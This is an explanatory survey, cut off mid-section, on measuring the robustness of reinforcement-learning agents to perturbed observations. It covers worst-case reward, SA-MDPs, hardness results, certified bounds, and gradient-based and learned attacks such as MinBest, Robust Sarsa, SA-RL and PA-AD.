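# Measuring the robustness of reinforcement-learning agents: worst-case reward, attack-agnostic measures and the limits of testing with one attack

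## Agents, observations and small perturbations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more numerical rewards. Agents built on neural networks have reached superhuman scores in Atari games and in Go. But these agents can lose most of their score when someone alters their observations by an amount that a person would not notice. Scores from normal play don't reveal this weakness, so researchers measure robustness separately, as the reward an agent still earns when its observations are slightly wrong.

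### The agent and its reward

At each time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, and the agent chooses an action aₜ according to its policy π, which maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. The environment then gives a reward rₜ and moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this setup is called a Markov decision process. An episode is one run of the task, from the starting state until the game ends or time runs out, and the episode reward is the sum of its rewards. The agent's clean reward, which many papers call "natural reward", is its average episode reward over many episodes with nothing perturbed.

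Training algorithms usually maximise a slightly different sum, in which later rewards count for less:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Most of the theory in this field concerns discounted sums, but most published test results are undiscounted episode rewards.

The action-value function Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In Pong, moving the paddle away from an approaching ball brings no immediate penalty, but it has a low Q-value because the agent soon loses a point.

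Nearly all the agents discussed below are trained with DQN, A3C or PPO. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, which trains a network with one output per action to estimate the Q-values. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which trains a network to output a probability for each action. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which can do the same or handle continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. For continuous actions, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the agent draws its action from that curve.

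Most test environments are either simulated Atari 2600 games or robot bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Atari games, the agent observes images. Preprocessing usually shrinks each frame to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels and stacks the last four so that motion is visible. The agent has between 4 and 18 actions in the games of the original DQN study, and its reward is the change in the game score. In MuJoCo, the agent observes a short list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, with 11 numbers for the Hopper robot and 111 for the four-legged Ant, and its actions are continuous.

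### Changing what the agent sees

An observation perturbation changes what the agent observes but not the actual state of its environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS readings. If a reading is wrong, a route that would be safe from the reported position can run into a wall from the real one. Sensor noise or a malicious person can cause such an error. The cause makes little difference for measurement, since the aim is to find out how much harm an error of a given size can do. From here on, "attacker" means a procedure that chooses the errors to lower the agent's episode reward.

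Without a limit on the errors the exercise would be trivial: an attacker who could show the agent anything at all could blindfold it. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε. The usual rule is that no single number in the observation may change by more than ε. The observations that the rule permits in state s form a set, the ball of allowed observations:

B_ε(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

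The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest absolute change in any one entry. The budget ε applies separately at each step, so in an episode of 1,000 steps the attacker may use the full ε 1,000 times.

For Atari, the standard small budget is 1/255. Digital images usually store each grey value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Agents receive these values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 1/255, about 0.004, is one level of grey. A change of that size is invisible on a screen, but the attacker may change every one of the 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values in the agent's input. Even if each value can only stay the same or move one level up or down, the attacker has up to 3 to the power 28,224 inputs to choose from at each step.

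Budgets for robot tasks are harder to picture. In MuJoCo, Zhang and colleagues apply ε to normalised readings, which have been rescaled and no longer carry physical units. They set ε to 0.05 for the walking robot Walker2d and to 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm. These values are comparable only within one task, so a larger ε in one environment does not imply a harder test than a smaller ε in another.

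The rule can also limit a quantity other than the largest single change, such as the total change. An attacker can then concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) apply such a rule to Pong. The best perturbation they found adds a fake ball below the real one, and the agent misses the real ball.

The paper by Huang and colleagues is the usual starting point for the history of the subject. Earlier work had shown that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Huang and colleagues used a method from that work that needs little computation to perturb the input of trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). The agents had been trained with DQN, A3C or TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. All three kinds were vulnerable, DQN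 agents the most. In many cases a budget of 0.001 was enough to cut the average episode reward by half or more. That is about a quarter of one grey level, so saving the frame as an ordinary image would erase the perturbation, which exists only in the finer-grained numbers that enter the network.

Sources differ on who discovered that adversarial examples can fool reinforcement-learning agents. Huang and colleagues call their study the first of adversarial examples presented to such an agent at test time. A survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, instead credits Behzadan and Munir with showing the weakness in DQN agents and treats Huang's result as later support. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared chosen perturbations with random noise and found the chosen ones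 an order of magnitude more effective. A test that only adds noise to the observations can therefore make a fragile agent look robust.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang and colleagues gave the problem its standard mathematical form in their 2020 paper. They start from an ordinary Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, the probabilities p that govern the next state, and the discount factor γ. To these they add B, the rule that assigns to each state its set of allowed observations. The result, (S, A, B, R, p, γ), is a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. The attacker is a function ν that turns each true state s into an observation ν(s) inside B(s), and a single step runs as follows:

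1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The attacker shows the agent ν(s).
3. The agent picks its action a from π(· | ν(s)), as if ν(s) were the truth.
4. The environment pays the reward and draws the next state from p(· | s, a), using the true s.

The formal analysis assumes that ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Many attacks meet this assumption because the agent's weights are fixed during a test, so the same state yields the same perturbation. An older model, the partially observable Markov decision process, also separates states from observations, but it draws observations from fixed probabilities and so cannot represent an error chosen to do the most damage. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) still uses the SA-MDP in essentially its original form, with B_ε(s)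 as the allowed set at every step.

A policy that does well in an SA-MDP can be quite different from one that does well in the ordinary task. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with three states, in which the attacker shows the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. The policy that is optimal in normal play earns nothing under this attack. A random policy is mediocre in normal play but earns just as much under attack, because its actions don't depend on what it observes. Ranking two agents by clean reward can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by reward under attack. Zhang and colleagues also prove that some SA-MDPs have no policy that is best in every state, because protecting the agent in one state may mean giving up reward in another.

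The quantity of interest for a trained agent is its worst-case reward, the lowest expected episode reward that any attacker within the budget can cause.

### What the attacker knows and may touch

Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know. A white-box attacker has the agent's network, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel influences the choice of action. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) adopts a version in which the attacker knows the policy and can observe states, actions and rewards, but does not know the environment's transition rules and cannot interfere with the environment directly.

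A black-box attacker does not have access to the agent's weights. Huang and colleagues tested two such attackers. The first knew the training algorithm and the network's design, trained a substitute agent on the same game, and used perturbations computed for the substitute against the target. The second did not know the training algorithm either. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but in most games even the second attacker could significantly lower the agent's reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced another black-box attack, which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking network that is rewarded for lowering the agent's reward. This attack requires running the agent many times but does not require access to its internals.

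Someone who tests their own agent has its weights, so white-box access is the natural assumption when the goal is to learn how badly the agent can perform. Testing without that access may understate the danger.

These perturbations happen after training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) distinguish test-time attacks, in which the policy is fixed and only its input changes, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training so that the agent learns the wrong thing. The robustness measures in the following sections concern test-time attacks. Perturbed observations are only one kind of disturbance. In *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) list them beside altered actions, changed physics and delays.

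### Why image classification is a poor guide

Many of the methods here come from research on image classifiers. On a single Atari frame, an agent closely resembles a classifier, since it takes in pixels and selects one of a few options. But when a perturbation makes a classifier mislabel one picture, the next picture is unaffected, so the share of pictures still labelled correctly is a fair summary of the damage.

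When a perturbation changes an agent's action, it also changes the next state, and so the observations and choices that follow for the rest of the episode. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that perturbations in reinforcement learning compound along the agent's path, unlike in supervised learning. The number of changed actions is therefore an unreliable estimate of lost reward. Liang and colleagues give the example of two agents that both get home safely in normal conditions, one by a route close to a bomb and the other by a route well clear of it. The same small deviation kills the first agent and hardly delays the second. A changed action can also be harmless if it is about as good as the original.

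The bomb example suggests that some of the weakness lies in the plan and would remain even if the network were perfect. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in their 2021 paper with an agent that used a table of the best move for each square of a small grid instead of a neural network. The agent walked straight to its target when undisturbed, but an attacker who could shift its reported position by one square repeatedly steered it into a trap.

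### The agents that recur as test subjects

Researchers usually try out robustness measures on agents trained to withstand perturbed observations. Andam and colleagues sort the training methods into those that add a penalty to the training objective (SA-DQN, SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR-RL) and those that train the agent on attacked episodes (the two ATLA methods, which train against an attacker).

- SA-DQN and SA-PPO, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, penalise the network during training when a perturbation within the budget could change its preferred action (DQN) or shift its distribution over actions (PPO).
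- RADIAL, from Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, builds its penalty from certified output bounds, which are proven lower and upper limits on the network's outputs over all perturbations within the budget, and has versions for DQN, A3C and PPO.
- ATLA-PPO, from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, alternates between training the agent and training an attacking network against it.
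- PA-ATLA-PPO, from Sun and colleagues, keeps that alternation but uses a more efficient attacker, in which one component learns the direction in which to push the agent's choices and another computes the perturbation that does so.
- WocaR-RL, from Liang and colleagues, trains an extra network to estimate how much reward the agent would keep under the worst attack, and steers the agent towards actions that score well on that estimate as well as in normal play.

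Some researchers call training methods based on proven bounds "certified defenses". Oikarinen and colleagues do not use this name for their own method. They consider it misleading because such training provides no guarantees for unseen inputs.

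## What worst-case reward means and why it is hard to compute

Training methods such as SA-DQN and WocaR-RL try to preserve an agent's reward under every attack within the budget. To check whether they succeed, a tester would ideally know the agent's worst-case reward:

R_wc = min_ν E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ], where ν(s) lies in B_ε(s) for every state s

Here ν is an attacker, T is the last step of the episode, and E is the average over everything left to chance: the starting state, random events in the environment and any randomness in the agent's choices. The minimum is taken over attackers, not over chance outcomes, so bad luck can push the reward in a single episode far below the agent's worst-case reward.

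An agent's worst-case reward can depend heavily on its starting state. Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe a three-state example with an agent that always takes the same action, so no attacker can influence it. Its discounted reward is 0 if it starts in state 1 and 100 if it starts in state 2 or 3. A single worst-case figure for this agent therefore depends on how often episodes begin in each state.

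Andam and colleagues write the discounted worst-case reward as J(π^wc), where π^wc is the agent's policy as distorted by the best possible attacker.

### Fixed sequences and attackers that react

Definitions of worst-case reward differ in how much freedom the attacker has. Oikarinen and colleagues take the minimum reward over a sequence of perturbations δ₀, δ₁, …, δ_T, one for each step. Read literally, this definition has the attacker fix the whole sequence before the episode begins. In the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker sees the true state at each step and then chooses what to show the agent.

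Whether an attacker must choose a perturbation in advance matters when chance plays a part. Suppose a coin flip sends a ball to the left or right of the screen, and the agent earns 10 points for catching it. One perturbation makes the agent miss on the left, another makes it miss on the right, and none works on both sides. If the attacker must choose before the coin flip, it guesses right half the time, so the agent earns 5 points on average. An attacker who waits to see where the ball goes can make the agent miss every time, so it earns 0.

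Both definitions give the same number if the agent and the environment are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state. The attacker can then predict the state at each step, so a fixed list of perturbations can do as much damage as a rule for reacting to states. The state has to include the time step, because otherwise only a list could perturb two visits to the same state differently. Oikarinen and colleagues removed one source of chance from their tests by making A3C and PPO agents always take their most probable action. From here on, R_wc refers to attackers that react, since they can do at least as much damage as attackers that use a list.

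### The attacker's own decision process

An attacker who wants to do the most damage has to plan, because a perturbation that costs the agent little now may lead it somewhere worse. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that this planning problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. The result is Lemma 1 in both their 2020 and 2021 papers. It rests on the fact that the agent's weights stay fixed during a test, so the attacker can treat the agent as one more part of the environment. The merged process has these parts:

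- The states are the true states of the original environment.
- The attacker's "action" in state s is the observation ŝ that it shows the agent.
- The next state depends on how the agent responds to ŝ. Its probability is p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a), which adds up the ways of reaching s′ through each action a.
- The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Observations outside the budget carry a penalty so large that the best attacker never uses them.

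The optimal policy of this merged process is the optimal attacker. By standard theory, under the usual conditions, a single deterministic attacker is optimal from every state.

The lemma applies to agents without memory, which respond to the same observation in the same way every time. If an agent remembers earlier observations, its response also depends on that memory, so the merged process has to include the memory in its states. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) worked with such an agent, which keeps a set of the true states that are consistent with everything it has seen and done. Some of the attackers they trained against it could see this set.

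Once the problem is a decision process, a recursion gives the agent's worst-case value V(s) in each state:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B_ε(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

For each observation ŝ that the budget allows, the formula calculates the agent's response, its immediate reward and the reward it could still get if the attacker keeps doing its worst. It then takes the lowest result. Zhang and colleagues proved that, when the discount factor γ is below 1, applying this formula repeatedly converges to the right values from any starting guess. For an episode of fixed length, one can set γ to 1 and work backwards from the last step.

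### A two-step example

In a simple deterministic task with two steps, the agent initially prefers action A, which gives a reward of 5 and leads to another 5. An attacker can perturb the agent into taking B or C instead. B gives 4 and normally leads to 5, but after B the attacker can force an action that gives −10. C gives 0 and leads to 5. No perturbation within the attacker's budget can change the second reward after A or C.

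| First action | Reward now | Next reward, no attacker | Next reward, worst case | Total, no attacker | Total, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 5 | −10 | 9 | −6 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The recursion starts with the second step. After A or C, the agent gets 5 whatever the attacker does. After B, the attacker can either let it get 5 or force −10, so the worst case is −10. At the first step, the attacker adds these values to the immediate rewards, which gives 10 for A, −6 for B and 5 for C. The lowest total, −6, is the agent's worst-case reward, and the best attacker reaches it through B.

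The clean values in the fifth column misleadingly suggest that B is almost as good as A and that C is the most harmful choice. An attacker who relies on them forces C and leaves the agent with 5 points, 11 more than the worst case. Sun and colleagues call such attackers "myopic" and describe the same pattern. A myopic attacker keeps the agent from its best action at each step, while the strongest attacker leads it into a trap.

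### The gridworld

One can solve the recursion exactly in a small enough task, such as the gridworld in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues. The agent, which has no neural network, earns +1 at the target, where the game ends, and −1 each time it enters a trap. An attacker who misreports the agent's position by one square keeps steering the agent into a trap.

Zhang and colleagues give the agent's reward under this attack as −∞, which fits an undiscounted sum over an endless episode. With their discount factor of 0.9, even a penalty of −1 at every step would add up to only −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

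Zhang and colleagues also computed a policy with memory for the same grid and attacker. It needed only eight internal states and earned close to the perfect reward. But they computed it against one fixed attacker, so that reward is not its worst-case reward. An attacker designed for this policy might lower its reward further.

### Finding the worst perturbation of a network

In the gridworld, the attacker has only a handful of observations to compare in each state. The search is much harder when the agent is a neural network that takes in images. Most networks in this field use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which units were active, the network would be a linear function, and its worst perturbation would be easy to compute. But perturbations can switch units on and off, and n switchable units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. The DQN network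 that Oikarinen and colleagues describe has about 22,000 units.

A problem with many combinations may still be easy, since a clever method might skip most of them. Complexity theory gives stronger evidence that a problem is hard. A problem is in the class NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield quick methods for everything in NP. Computer scientists widely believe that no NP-hard problem has a quick method. A problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is NP-complete.

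Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) uses 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, to explain why a problem of this kind is hard. In 3SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a given logical formula. One can build a ReLU network that computes the formula, so that a successful attack on the network exists only if the formula has a solution. A fast general method for attacking networks could therefore be used to solve 3SAT quickly.

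The result covers the kind of budget that researchers use for agents. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves it for the case in which each input value has its own lower and upper limit, as in B_ε(s). Even an approximate answer may be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) considers the smallest perturbation that changes a network's decision, measured as the total change over all inputs. It shows that, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly, no quick method can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n for a network with n units, which is about 9 for 10,000 units. This proof is for a limit on the total change, so it does not directly settle the case of a limit on each pixel.

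Narrow networks are no easier in general. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that the problem remains NP-complete for ReLU networks with at most four units in each layer. They also studied what happens when a network's output becomes its next input, as in a controller that acts again and again on the results of its own actions. The question is whether some allowed starting point ever leads to a given region, such as a crash. Its difficulty depends on the time limit:

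- If the computation may take time in proportion to the number of steps, the question is NP-complete.
- If the limit is an ordinary binary number, 20 digits are enough to stand for a million steps. The question is then complete for NEXP, a class that contains problems provably outside NP.
- Without a limit the question is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

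This setting differs from an attack on an agent, where the attacker chooses a new perturbation at every step and not just a starting point. Still, the results suggest that long episodes add difficulty even when the network used at each step is tiny.

These proofs all concern the hardest networks of a given kind. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* acknowledges that its networks are built to encode logical formulas and that it does not consider how likely such networks are to arise in practice. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, the proofs rule out a quick method that works for every agent, but a particular trained agent may be much easier to analyse.

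For an agent that always picks one of a few actions, the attacker only needs to know which actions it can force in each state, not the effect of every perturbation. With 18 actions, that means at most 18 yes-or-no questions per state, but answering each one requires searching the whole ball of allowed observations. Certified output bounds, which are proven limits on a network's outputs, avoid this search, but they count some actions as possible that no allowed perturbation can cause.

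### Planning over a whole episode

Even with perfect answers to these questions, the attacker would still have to plan which actions to force over the whole episode. If it can force either of two actions at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible action sequences. Oikarinen and colleagues say that R_wc is practically impossible to evaluate because the number of sequences grows this fast and the single-step problem is already NP-hard.

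The recursion can avoid listing every sequence by computing the worst continuation from each state once and reusing it for every sequence that reaches that state. This saves a lot of computation in a small grid, where paths often cross, but it helps little when there are too many states to list, as in a video game.

This also explains a result that seems to contradict the hardness proofs. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved that an attacker can compute the best attack on a fixed agent in polynomial time, which is what "quickly" means above. But they measure time against the size of a full description of the task, which lists every state and observation. In a grid of 100 squares, where the attacker can report the true square or one of four neighbours, the list has at most 500 pairs of state and observation. For an Atari agent,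 no computer could list even the observations allowed in a single state. McMahan and colleagues also found that the agent's problem is harder than the attacker's. If the attacker can alter observations, finding even an approximately best defence is NP-hard when measured against the full list.

In large tasks, Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the exact solution with a neural network that learns to attack. They put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing these attackers, because training a network does not guarantee the best solution. Sun and colleagues later showed that such an attacker can fall far short of the best attack when the observations are images. They trained one against a DQN agent that scores 21 in Pong, the highest possible score, and the agent still scored 20. A different attack with the same budget lowered its score to −21, the lowest possible.

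### Bounds from above and below

Although R_wc itself is usually out of reach, a tester can find numbers on either side of it:

certified lower bound ≤ R_wc ≤ expected reward under any actual attack

The right-hand side follows from the definition. R_wc is the minimum expected reward over all attackers within the budget, and any attack that a tester runs is one of them, so the reward under that attack cannot be lower than R_wc. On the left, a certified lower bound is a value that the expected reward is proved not to fall below under any attacker within the budget. That includes the strongest attacker, so the bound cannot be higher than R_wc.

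In the two-step example, the attacker that forces C shows that R_wc is at most 5. The first reward is never below 0 and the second is never below −10, so R_wc is at least −10. A tester who knew only these two bounds could conclude that R_wc lies between −10 and 5. The true value, −6, is in that range, but the range is too wide for the tester to tell whether the agent is safe. The tester could narrow it with a stronger attack, which would lower the upper end, or a more careful proof, which would raise the lower end.

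A low reward under attack therefore demonstrates a weakness, but a high one may only mean that the attack was poor. A high certified bound demonstrates robustness, but a low one may only mean that the proof was crude. Greedy worst-case reward can be higher or lower than R_wc.

Leaving every observation unchanged is also within the budget, so R_wc can never exceed the clean reward. However, the reward under a particular attack can be higher than the clean reward. In the 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, an SA-PPO agent controlling the Ant robot averaged 4,292 without an attack and 4,662 under an attack that tries to change its actions as much as possible. Oikarinen and colleagues saw smaller increases in several games. They point out that the agent's original path was probably not the best one, so an attack that aims only to change actions can accidentally push it onto a better path.

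The ordering holds only if all three quantities refer to the same task, budget and way of adding up rewards. It also applies to expected rewards, whereas published results are averages over a limited number of episodes. Under the same attack, an SA-PPO agent controlling Walker2d averaged 3,668 over 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,789. The standard error of that average is about 250, so the agent's expected reward under the attack could be several hundred points higher or lower.

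### Three meanings of "attack-agnostic"

"Attack-agnostic" can describe a measure, a training method or a benchmark, but only the measure avoids running attacks when the agent is tested. Oikarinen and colleagues use the term for greedy worst-case reward, which they compute from certified output bounds without running any attack. From here on, "attack-agnostic measure" means a score of this kind.

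A training method is attack-agnostic if it does not need episodes played under attack. Andam and colleagues favour attack-agnostic methods that add a penalty to the training objective, because collecting attacked episodes takes extra data. But an agent's training method is not a measure of its robustness, and they still tested their finished agents against a large and varied set of attackers adapted to those agents.

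A benchmark can be attack-agnostic in the looser sense that its results do not depend on one particular attack. *RoAd-RL* (2026), for example, presents a benchmark with interchangeable policies, attacks, defences and metrics, and computes robustness scores over several budgets and random seeds. But even the lowest expected reward across all the attacks such a benchmark runs is only an upper bound on R_wc, because the benchmark may not include the strongest attack.

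## How attacks search for the worst case

The reward an agent earns under a particular attack is an upper bound on its worst-case reward, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. Every attack has an objective, which is a quantity to maximize or minimize, and a method of searching for perturbations that do this. An attack can miss the worst case because its objective differs from the agent's episode reward, or because its search doesn't find the best perturbations for that objective.

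Most published tests use some of these six attacks:

| Attack | What it optimises | What it needs | Is its optimum always the worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinBest | Lowest probability of the agent's preferred action | The agent's network | No |
| MinQ, or critic attack | Lowest estimated value of the agent's next action | The agent's network and a value function | No |
| MaxDiff, or MAD | Largest change in the agent's choice | The agent's network | No |
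| Robust Sarsa | As MinQ, with a value function trained for the attack | The agent's network and some episodes | No |
| SA-RL | Lowest reward over the whole episode | Many episodes, but no access to the network | Yes |
| PA-AD | Lowest reward over the whole episode | Many episodes and the agent's network | Yes, if it also solves each single step exactly |

### Gradient steps

All of these attacks except SA-RL have to find a good perturbation of one observation at a time. They do this with the gradient of the objective, which tells the attacker how quickly the objective changes as each pixel or sensor value changes. The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which, as Schott and colleagues explain, takes a single gradient step. With a limit on the largest change, the usual version moves every value by the full budget in the direction that helps the attacker:

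ŝ = s + ε · sign(g)

Here g is the gradient at the true observation s, with its sign reversed if the attacker wants to reduce the objective. If the network were linear, this perturbation would be the worst one. In a real network the gradient changes as units switch on and off, so a direction that works well close to s may work poorly at distance ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. It recalculates the gradient after each step and pulls any value that has moved by more than ε back to that limit. PGD usually finds a better perturbation than FGSM, but it can still stop at one that is better than its close neighbours without being the best overall.

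Two attacks with the same objective can differ in strength if they search differently. In the Atari tests by Sun and colleagues, MinBest used a single FGSM step, while MinQ and MaxDiff used 10 steps each. Part of the difference between their results may therefore come from the search rather than the objective.

### One-step attacks

MinBest makes the agent's preferred action less likely:

minimise π(a⁺ | ŝ) over all ŝ in B_ε(s)

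The preferred action a⁺ is the one with the highest Q-value for a DQN agent, or the most probable one for an A3C agent. Since a DQN outputs values, not probabilities, the attacker first converts them with the softmax function, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities. Huang and colleagues used the MinBest objective in their 2017 study. MinBest does not control which action replaces the preferred one, so the agent may switch to its second choice and lose almost no reward.

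Pattanaik and colleagues addressed this weakness in 2018 by pushing the agent towards the action with the lowest value. The general form of their idea is MinQ:

minimise Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a) over all ŝ in B_ε(s)

The sum is the expected value of the agent's next action when it sees ŝ but is really in s. MinQ needs an estimate of Q. A DQN agent learns one, but A3C and PPO normally learn only the value of each state, not of each action.

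MaxDiff does without values altogether. It looks for the observation that changes the agent's choice the most:

maximise D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) ) over all ŝ in B_ε(s)

D measures the distance between two probability distributions. For continuous actions, the attacker can instead maximise the distance between the action the agent would normally take and the one it takes under attack. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this version as a standard comparison. At the true observation the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so there is no gradient to follow. The search therefore has to start from a slightly perturbed observation.

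Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that if no perturbation can change an agent's action probabilities much, no attacker can reduce its reward much. This theorem motivates MaxDiff, but its converse is false, because a large change in the agent's choice may be harmless.

An attacker without the agent's weights can approximate MaxDiff. Zhang and colleagues tested one such attack, called Snooping, in 2021. The attacker records the agent's states and actions for 100 episodes, trains an imitator on them, computes MaxDiff perturbations for the imitator, and applies these to the real agent's observations. A PPO agent on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, earned 1,637 under Snooping and 1,836 under MaxDiff. Access to the weights mattered more on Ant, where the reward was 3,668 under Snooping and 1,759 under MaxDiff.

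### How one-step attacks miss the strongest attack

Sun and colleagues prove in an appendix that each of these objectives can lead an attacker away from the worst case. Their proof for MinBest uses a small task with two decisions, and the following numbers satisfy its conditions.

The agent first chooses between stopping, which earns 7 points, and continuing. If it continues, it chooses between an option worth 10 points and one worth 0. It continues with probability 0.8, and at the second decision it picks the better option with probability 0.8. The attacker can shift each probability by up to 0.2.

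| | Chance of continuing | Chance of picking the 10 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| MinBest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Attack on the second decision only | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Strongest attacker | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Without an attacker, continuing is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, so it is the preferred action. MinBest makes the agent less likely to continue. But the attacker will also disturb the second decision, which reduces the value of continuing to 6 points, less than the 7 for stopping. The strongest attacker therefore makes the agent continue every time. MinBest's perturbation of the first decision helps the agent, so the attack would do more damage without it.

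MinQ fails in the same way, because it compares the 7 points for stopping with the undisturbed value of 8. If D is the total change in probability, MaxDiff gives the same score to lowering the chance of continuing from 0.8 to 0.6 as to raising it to 1.0, so it finds the strongest attack here only by chance.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, no optimal solution of the MinBest objective is a strongest attacker. For MinQ and MaxDiff, they state only that some optimal solutions can fall short. These results don't depend on the search method, so an attacker with any of these objectives could still miss the worst case, even with perfect gradients and unlimited computing time.

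### Robust Sarsa

A more practical problem is that MinQ's value function may be a poor guide. In the 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, a critic attack did no better than random noise against PPO agents in two environments. On Walker2d, the agent earned 3,424 under the critic attack and 3,007 under noise. On HalfCheetah, it earned 5,761 under the critic attack and 5,486 under noise.

Zhang and colleagues designed Robust Sarsa in 2020 to guide attacks better. The attacker runs the agent without perturbations and learns a new action-value function from the recorded episodes. The learning method, Sarsa, is named after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Robust Sarsa adds a penalty that discourages the estimated value from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, which makes the function's gradients more reliable. The attacker then runs MinQ with the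 new function.

Robust Sarsa was much more effective, reducing the same agents' reward to 1,336 on Walker2d and 489 on HalfCheetah. For each agent, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 value functions with different settings and reported the lowest result.

Robust Sarsa is a learned attack, since it trains a value function against the particular agent, but it is still a one-step attack. The value function estimates what the agent will earn if nobody disturbs it after the current step. In the task above, even a perfect estimate would give continuing a value of 8, so the attacker would discourage the agent from continuing.

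### SA-RL

An attacker can avoid this problem by learning from the damage it causes over whole episodes. For a fixed agent, finding the strongest attacker is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, and Zhang and colleagues turned this result into an attack in 2021. They called it the "optimal" attack, but later papers usually call it SA-RL, the name that Sun and colleagues gave it. The attacker is a neural network, and each step of its training runs as follows:

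1. The attacking network reads the true state and outputs a change for every value in the observation.
2. The procedure limits each change to the budget and shows the result to the agent.
3. The agent acts, and the environment pays it a reward r.
4. The attacking network receives −r.

After a batch of such steps, PPO or another reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the attacking network. Because the attacker collects rewards over the whole episode, it can learn actions that slightly reduce its reward now but increase it by more later.

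The Robust Sarsa attack made the Ant and HalfCheetah agents stop moving, and they collected a small positive reward. The SA-RL attack made them run in the opposite direction, which gave them a large negative reward.

SA-RL is a black-box attack, so it doesn't use the agent's weights even when the tester has them. The attacking network has to learn entirely by trial and error, and for an Atari agent it must output 28,224 numbers at every step.

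### PA-AD

Sun and colleagues designed PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) to make this learning problem smaller. Many different perturbations lead an agent to the same action, and only the action affects what happens next. PA-AD therefore splits the attack into a "director", which learns which action to push the agent towards, and an "actor", which calculates a perturbation that makes the agent take it. The actor needs no training because it only uses gradients of the agent's network.

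At each step, the director reads the true state and sends the actor a target. The actor searches the allowed observations for the one that best achieves this target. The agent acts on that observation, and the director receives the negative of the agent's reward.

The target depends on the kind of agent:

- If the agent always takes its top-rated action from a short list, the target is one action â. The actor maximises its lead over the others, π(â | ŝ) − max π(a | ŝ), where the maximum is over all actions except â.
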